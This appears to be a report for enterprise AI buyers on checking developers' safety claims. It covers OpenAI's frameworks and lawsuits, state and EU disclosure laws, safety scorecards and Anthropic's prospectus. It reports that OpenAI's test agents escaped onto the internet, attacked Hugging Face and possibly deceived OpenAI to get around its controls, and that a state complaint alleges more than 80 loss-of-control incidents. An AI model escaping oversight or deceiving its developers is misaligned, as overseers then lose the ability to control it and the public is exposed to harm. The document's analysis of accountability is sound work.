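OpenAI's safety frameworks are little help in judging these allegations. The Preparedness Framework concerns harm to thousands of people at once, and OpenAI handles smaller harms through other safety measures. A model could therefore meet every requirement in the framework and still give a patient dangerous advice about a drug. The suits concern the consumer chatbot, which may behave differently from a hospital's version, but a hospital planning to let patients use an OpenAI model should test for this kind of failure.

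"Safe" is also a vague claim, with no threshold a customer could check it against. Companies sometimes defend such words in court as general praise that no reasonable person would take literally. State attorneys general have more power than a customer because they can demand internal documents. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users. If the company's records show that staff knew of serious problems while it was reassuring the public, even a vague statement could cost OpenAI a lot of money.

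### The resignation of David Robinson

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

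Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a product, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these grow in scale as the models become more capable. He wanted rigour closer to that of a nuclear power plant. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

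Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because few people could know better how OpenAI produces its system cards. But it is a judgement about pace and culture, which he made after deciding to leave, and it doesn't by itself show that any particular report was false. OpenAI's reply is no easier to check, and it doesn't necessarily contradict him, since a company can improve its safety measures every month and still be too careless.

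A buyer can turn the criticism into specific questions, such as how many days the safety team had between receiving the final version of the latest model and publishing its system card, and whether the team has ever asked for a delay.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from mid-November 2026, announced agreements with METR and three other outside organisations. The other three are Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive their users and developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings.

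Each organisation agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI. The organisations publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. As with METR's work at Anthropic, readers must trust that the redactions don't remove the most important evidence.

The new agreements go further than either of OpenAI's frameworks. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to outside evaluations only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It could presumably end the agreements without breaking that commitment.

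Scope matters because an assessor might study deception in one model without examining how OpenAI decides on releases. A favourable report would then not address Robinson's criticism or the states' allegations. A buyer should read the scope before the findings, as with a SOC 2 report.

Delays could also make a report much less useful. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra in seven months, so a report published a few months late might describe a model many customers had already stopped using. A request for a delay is weaker than a veto, but an assessor that wants to keep its access has a reason to agree. Assessors could help by stating when they finished their work and whether OpenAI asked them to wait.

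### Which commitments an outsider can check

The disputes over fine-tuning, GPT-5.3-Codex and the late update each began with a fairly specific statement by OpenAI that someone could check against a document or a date. Many of OpenAI's other commitments are much less specific, which makes them harder to check.

| OpenAI's commitment | How an outsider could show that it had broken it |
|---|---|
| Publish material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Compare two versions and their dates |
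| Publish test results with each major release | Look for the system card on the day of release |
| Review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year | Very difficult, because a review need not lead to a new version |
| "Sufficiently minimize" severe risks before releasing a High model | Almost impossible without inside access |
| Seek outside experts' input, which it "may" do | Impossible |

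Even the first commitment has a gap, because OpenAI decides which changes are material. Whoever left fine-tuning out of the 2025 log might have considered it minor.

Choosing the supplier with the fewest disputes of this kind would be a mistake, because a company can avoid them by promising nothing specific. Midas could accuse OpenAI of breaking its rule on misalignment only because OpenAI had written one. If buyers penalize broken promises but ignore vague ones, they give every developer a reason to make its next framework vaguer.

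A large customer can instead ask for precise terms in its own contract. For example, OpenAI might agree to give the customer 30 days' notice of any reduction in its testing, or to disclose whether its chief executive had overruled the Safety Advisory Group on a model the customer uses. If OpenAI refused, the customer would at least know which published assurances the company was unwilling to put in a contract.

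## Disclosure laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Most of the safety promises described so far were voluntary, and a developer could drop them with few consequences. That changed for the largest developers on 1 January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect. New York and Illinois have similar laws that start on 1 January 2027. The European Union regulates the same companies, but they send most of their safety documents to a regulator, where customers can't read them.

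### Who California's law covers

California's SB 53 would probably be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States, according to *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to any "frontier developer" that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need more than nine months to do that many.

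Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they cannot be fined under SB 53 for failing to do so.

The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The law therefore doesn't cover a model that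 gives individual patients dangerous advice about a drug, even if it does so often. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same thresholds for casualties and property damage.

### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it runs only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company that rarely used outside assessors could probably comply by saying so, as it could under the Seoul commitments.

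The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. In April 2026, Meta removed the explicit promise to stop development from its framework and explained the new version only in general terms. If Meta relies on that version in California, a court might have to decide whether the change was material and whether a general explanation is enough.

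Developers must also publish a transparency report no later than the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card that contains all the required information.

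SB 53's deadline would have helped in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could use for three weeks before Google published its model card. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, whatever it calls the release, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google called its release experimental and might have tried to use that exception, but the argument would have been weak for a product open to everyone.

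Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. These rules are stricter than Anthropic's policy, which also allows redactions for unspecified "other reasons". However, the transparency report only has to include summaries, so a developer can leave out an unfavorable test result without redacting anything.

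SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This exemption could make it hard to enforce the ban against a statement that is literally true but misleading, like Anthropic's August claim about the speed of its research.

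### What only the state receives

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally. They do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger to life, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

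Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, as are whistleblowers' reports to the Attorney General. From January 2027, the two offices will produce yearly reports with anonymised totals. A bank might learn how many incidents developers reported, but not whether any involved its supplier.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights qualifies only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to tell even the state about a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

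The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the parts of the definition that require a death or injury don't apply. The incident could still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute both conditions.

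### Enforcement since January 2026

Only the Attorney General can seek fines under California's law, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law's safety and liability provisions.

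California does not appear to have collected any fine under SB 53 by early December 2026. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came from a watchdog, the Midas Project, rather than the state. However, the Attorney General opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. The office is also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, according to its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

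California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, while publicly disclosing 27.

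OpenAI said the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

Under the older laws, the state can ask a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models and to take away profits from the alleged violations. SB 53 provides for neither. The fine under the older laws is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger.

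Private groups are trying the same legal route. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names as defendants Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two companies belonging to SpaceX, xAI's parent. Public Citizen and two other groups joined the complaint. The groups want a court order, not damages, so a customer that lost money would have to bring its own case even if they win.

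### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as sharing a core template of published frameworks, transparency reports and confidential incident reports. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, fines and audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
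|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | Attorney General |

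In New York, a developer must report an incident once it has a "reasonable belief" that one has happened, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so it can't wait to finish a long internal investigation. But reporting deadlines don't help if the developer doesn't notice the incident. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began.

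Sources differ on New York's maximum fine for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the cap at $1 million per violation, while the governor's December 2025 announcement put it at $3 million for violations after the first. In Illinois, the cap rises to $3 million after the first violation, according to a brief by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

New York's new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can write detailed rules. The department also supervises many banks and insurers, so a New York bank's supervisor may have a report of an incident at the bank's AI supplier that the bank doesn't know about.

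The biggest addition in Illinois's law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is that large developers must hire an independent auditor. Neither California nor New York requires this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

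Like a SOC 2 examination, these audits will check compliance, in this case with the law and the developer's own framework. If the framework allows the chief executive to accept any remaining risk, an auditor can confirm that this happened, but that tells a hospital little about whether the decision was wise. The developer also hires the auditor. Still, an auditor with good access could settle disputes that outsiders can't, such as whether OpenAI ran every test its framework requires.

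### The European Union's design

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue for developers. The developer of such a model must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

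The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies detail that the EU AI Act lacks. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signers are presumed to comply with the Act (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Signers send the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

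The Commission's first list of signers, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act still applies to Meta.

Mistral signed, but it never published the framework it promised in Seoul. If it has a model above the EU threshold, it should have written a framework and sent it to the AI Office. A bank considering Mistral could then ask for that document.

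The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Martino Lena, its main powers are to demand documents, evaluate models itself and ask developers to correct problems. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the developers.

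The AI Office is therefore much better able than a customer to check whether a developer's private evidence supports its public claims, but it has no general duty to tell customers what it finds. A bank could reasonably take some comfort from these powers, though the Office has been enforcing the rules for only a few months, which is too short a time to show how it will use them.

### The White House commitment

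At the federal level, the United States still relies on voluntary promises. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, and commission independent external audits. An independent committee of each company's board is to review progress reports on the controls.

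The promise of audits sounds similar to Illinois's law, but to check whether a company had kept the promise, an outsider would need to know what standard applies, who counts as independent, when the first audit is due and whether anyone may read the result. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports only broad requirements for the assessments and no means of enforcing them.

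Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters to customers because the Commission is the federal agency that usually acts when a company breaks a public promise. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the agreement a positive step in many ways but sees open questions. For now, the agreement deserves about the same weight from a buyer as any other company statement.

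### What customers can read and do

| Regime | What a customer can read | What stops at the regulator | What a customer can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework, transparency reports, reasons for redactions | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Report an incident to the state |
| New York | Much the same as in California | Incident reports | Complain to the state |
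| Illinois | Much the same, plus what the law requires developers to publish from audits | Incident reports, confidential audit material | Complain to the state |
| European Union | Summaries in some cases; technical documentation for companies that build on a model | Full frameworks and model reports | Companies that build on a model can file a formal complaint |
| Joint Commitment | Whatever the signers choose to publish | No regulator involved | Nothing under the commitment itself |

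None of the three state laws lets a customer sue a developer for breaking it. Carahsoft notes this about the Illinois law, and IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes it about New York's. In California, a customer that has lost money could try suing under the Unfair Competition Law, as the private groups are doing. The customer can also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

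Customers in Europe have somewhat better rights if they build their own product on a developer's model. Under the AI Act, the developer must give them enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do, and they may file a complaint with the AI Office if they think the developer has broken the rules. These rights probably cover a bank that builds a loan assistant on OpenAI's API, but not one that only buys ChatGPT subscriptions for its staff.

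A contract can fill the largest gap. A bank could require its supplier to tell it about any incident that involves the model the bank uses and that the supplier must report to a state, by the same deadline. The supplier will already have written the report, so this adds little work. If the supplier resists for fear of leaks, the bank could accept a shorter notice without technical details.

### Trust, verification and who writes the standards

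*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, makes the strongest general case for laws of this kind. Policymakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this problem by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law leaves it to them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, which public bodies then check.

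Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One is now at Anthropic, one at California's Office of Emergency Services and one, an adviser to the project, at OpenAI. Singer and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge gaps in the law, writing that California needs to build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

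Verification is the weaker of the two halves in California. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer or test a model. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but the complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company answered them with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Illinois's audits and the EU AI Office's evaluations come closer to the verification that Singer and colleagues describe.

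Martino Lena's more basic objection is that the companies still define what regulators check. Her best example comes from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task.

Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 such tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. OpenAI's method counts refusals as successes and gives a score of 70%, but a developer that counted them as failures would report 40%. If both set their danger threshold at 50%, only OpenAI would have to add safeguards. Both could comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code, and a customer comparing the two scores would conclude that OpenAI's model was more dangerous.

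Martino Lena does not want regulators to choose the scoring method, and thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong target when the technology changes so fast. She proposes that the AI Office list the points where developers have to make such judgements, and that each developer state and justify its choice at each point. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also prefers mandatory transparency to detailed rules as a starting point, for much the same reason.

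SB 53 lets California fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which strengthens the incentive to write vague ones. Her proposal would also weaken that incentive. If developers had to answer a required list of questions, readers could easily spot a vague answer by comparing it with a competitor's precise one.

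## Public scorecards of AI companies

Few security teams have time to compare several developers' documents line by line, but two public scorecards cover much of that comparison. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on how responsibly they develop AI, and a group of university researchers scores them on how much they disclose. Anthropic ranks first in the institute's index but receives less than half the available points from the researchers.

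### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute chooses them mainly by model capability, but includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator is whether outside experts can test a model before its release. The evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026, came mostly from system cards, company policies, benchmark results and news reports.

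In April the institute also sent the companies 35 survey questions about things they rarely publish, such as their financial ties to outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in earlier editions.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

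| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F | D |
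| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | D- |

The table leaves out two domains. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company got more than a D+ for it. Dropping existential safety, which a bank might consider irrelevant to its purchase, would not change the order of the top four. Anthropic would score about 2.9, OpenAI 2.4, Google 2.2 and Meta 1.5.

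The reviewers' reasons are more useful to a buyer than the letter grades. The reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. The index also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google clarify who has the authority to halt a release. A buyer could ask its supplier about both points.

### How the transparency index works

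*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies in December 2025, each on its flagship model. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. The index has 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four concern the resources behind the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and risks, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

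The researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report covering all 100 indicators, and seven agreed. The researchers wrote reports for six others from public information and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then had a week to respond to their draft scores. Many supplied corrections or new information, and the average score rose by almost ten points.

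| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Researchers |
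| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | 14 | Researchers |

One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, but only the figures in the table are consistent with the paper's reported average.

### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a stronger claim than the comparison justifies.

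Most of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Five companies from the 2024 edition were missing in 2025, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell 6 points, from about 55 to 49, compared with 17 points for the whole index.

Even those 6 points are hard to interpret, because the researchers also changed the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the rest by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Some became stricter. A company could previously earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in companies, indicators and reporting methods may all have contributed to the fall.

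They did find some clear cases of companies disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. In 2024 Amazon said it would tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. It disclosed no such procedure for its newer Nova models, although its cloud service labels each model with a stage in its life cycle. A bank that has to retest its loan assistant whenever the model changes would want to ask Amazon whether it will get notice and time to switch.

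Companies also became less willing to take part. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which runs the project, reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. So transparency probably declined, but by much less than the 17-point drop suggests. No 2026 edition appears to be out yet.

### Why Anthropic's results differ

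Anthropic's two results differ mostly because the indexes measure different things. In the transparency index, it earned at most 3 of the 34 points for the resources used to build its model, but about two-thirds of the remaining points. For 27 indicators, it gave the same answer, that the information was proprietary. The Future of Life Institute's index has no indicator for training data or computing power, so Anthropic's secrecy about them did not lower its score there.

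The indexes mostly agree where they overlap. For example, the institute credits Anthropic as the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a specification of how it wants them to behave. The researchers gave Anthropic full marks for disclosing its policy on model behaviour.

Anthropic also left the researchers to write its report, although it discussed the draft with them at length. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Companies that decline to take part are probably more secretive in general, which would explain some of the gap. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend only on public material, such as a change log, and the companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher on those, averaging 4.6 points out of 6 compared with 3.5. Anthropic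 might have gained some points by writing its own report, but nobody can say how many.

Total scores can also hide the difference that matters most to a customer. Anthropic scored 11 points higher than OpenAI and disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI did. One of those two was the policy on keeping and deleting user data. The researchers accepted OpenAI's explanation, but thought Anthropic had left it unclear how a deletion request affects the data used to train current and future models. A hospital may care more about that item than about all the items on which Anthropic was ahead.

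### IBM's 95 is a score for openness

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the transparency index's history. IBM disclosed its sources of licensed training data, which no other company did, and estimated that it had spent about $10 million building its Granite 3 8B model. It earned every available point for disclosing the resources used to build the model.

None of this means that Granite is safe. A company earns the point for risk evaluation by testing its model before release and publishing the results. IBM published scores for seven kinds of harm, ranging from 0.81 for leaking personal data to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better, but it would have earned the same point with scores of 0.2. The published scores are labelled Granite 3.0, although the index lists IBM's model as Granite 3.3.

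A company can earn some points without disclosing the information requested. If it says that it lacks a figure, such as the energy its cloud provider used, and names the party that has it, the researchers award the point. They made this rule after talking to the companies, and it is fair to developers that rent their computers. But a buyer should read the company's answer before relying on the point.

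A low score doesn't mean that a model is dangerous, either. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies that sell mainly to businesses, such as IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, have more reason to be open because their customers take on some of the model's risks. The institute does not grade IBM. METR's list of safety frameworks has only a summary of IBM's existing governance, so IBM's score of 95 is little evidence of how it would handle a model with dangerous abilities.

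### Silence counts against a company

Both indexes give low marks to companies that publish little. This is correct for the transparency index, which is meant to measure disclosure, but it is more of a problem for the AI Safety Index, because its grades are supposed to reflect safety practices.

Mistral, for example, got an F for its safety framework because it has not published one. The lack of a published framework is only weak evidence about how Mistral manages risks in private. The institute admits that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A company that exaggerated its safeguards could therefore get a better grade than one that did not disclose real ones.

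A company that ignores the institute's survey leaves the reviewers with less evidence and loses credit on one of the ten indicators for information sharing, which is whether it answered the survey. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition for which it stopped answering. The missing survey is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the reviewers also had substantial complaints about xAI, including reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. An outsider can't tell how much of the drop came from each.

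The survey produces information that a buyer would struggle to get elsewhere. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California law had required it to report some of them since January. It was also the only company to explain how its external testing related to internal use, and it acknowledged that the testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The index recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. OpenAI still got the best marks for risk assessment, so its candour does not seem to have hurt its score much.

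### The reviewers and the publisher

The institute publishes the average of the reviewers' grades but keeps the individual grades confidential. A B and a D average to the same grade as two Cs, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed. The reviewers could also weight the indicators differently. The difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 is therefore too small to mean anything, but the reviewers' discretion can't explain the far larger gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

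The institute replies that experts should be able to emphasise what they consider most important, though it concedes that this freedom makes the results less consistent. It gave all the experts the same evidence and absolute standards for each grade. One advantage of its index over the university researchers' for tracking trends is that it kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added only two.

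The politics of the index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, are a reasonable concern. The institute lists the index on its website alongside its campaigns, under the slogan "Fighting for a human future." One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could be very careful and still disagree with that. The indicator seems to have little effect on grades, though. Z.ai is the only one of the nine companies whose chief executive signed, and it got a D for information sharing.

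The institute says it chose reviewers with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and left the grading to them. Several reviewers have long warned about extreme risks from AI, which may make them stricter than other experts. That would tend to lower every company's grade, so the ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than their letter grades. A buyer that required at least a B would exclude all nine companies.

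The university researchers also have ties to the industry, which they disclose. One moved to Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, according to the paper. Another helped write the EU's code of practice for AI models.

### Old evidence and shared evidence

Both scorecards are already partly out of date. Stanford CRFM (2025) based its scores on models including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer ones. The institute's cut-off was in June, before the Hugging Face attack and before xAI published its current framework, so xAI's D is for the previous version. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". METR staff have since gained access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, which is still short of a full audit but makes the reviewer's remark incomplete.

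The institute publishes its index twice a year, so a new edition may soon correct some of this. Until then, a buyer can follow the links in the evidence tables at the back of the report to the original documents and check whether each has changed since June.

Agreement between scorecards can also be misleading. SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored twelve companies' frameworks in 2025, maintains its own ratings, last updated in July 2026. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for safety frameworks, although its own reviewers did the grading. If both rate a framework poorly, the buyer has two opinions of much the same material. Disagreement would be more informative, because the buyer could then look up the disputed passage.

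The two main indexes are little help with some of the risks that worry customers most. The institute says it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because companies rarely disclose this. In the transparency index, 8 of the 13 companies earned a point for describing their protections, but the researchers did not judge whether those protections would work. Neither index tests models on a customer's own work.

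A scorecard that tests models directly may be more relevant to how a model behaves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how leading models behave when they work as autonomous agents. The differences were large, and open-weight models did worst. A bank that plans to let a model send payments or change records would learn more from results like these than from IBM's score of 95, as long as the tracker had tested the version the bank intends to use.

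## Anthropic's share prospectus and what investors learn from it

When the Future of Life Institute grades companies, it has to assume their official reports are truthful. Readers have more reason to trust a share prospectus, because investors can sue if it is misleading. Anthropic published its first prospectus on 26 October 2026 and sold shares to the public about three weeks later.

### What an S-1 is

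Before a US company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its managers and its risks. SEC staff read the statement and send questions, and the company files amendments until the SEC declares the statement effective. Anthropic filed amendments on 2 and 10 November. On 18 November, the day its statement took effect, Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion.

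The SEC does not check whether the statements in Anthropic's prospectus are true. The cover of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. An accounting firm audits the financial statements, and the banks selling the shares investigate the company to protect themselves. But nobody outside Anthropic has to test what it writes about the safety of its models.

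Legal liability makes up for some of this. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that readers needed. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, as they normally would if they sued over a blog post. Directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they show that they took reasonable care, so many people with money at stake read the text before it is published.

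Investors could claim far more than the maximum fine under California's SB 53, which is $1 million per violation. Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious safety failure, and its shares had fallen from $83 to $60 by the time investors sued. They could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion for all 980 million shares, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause.

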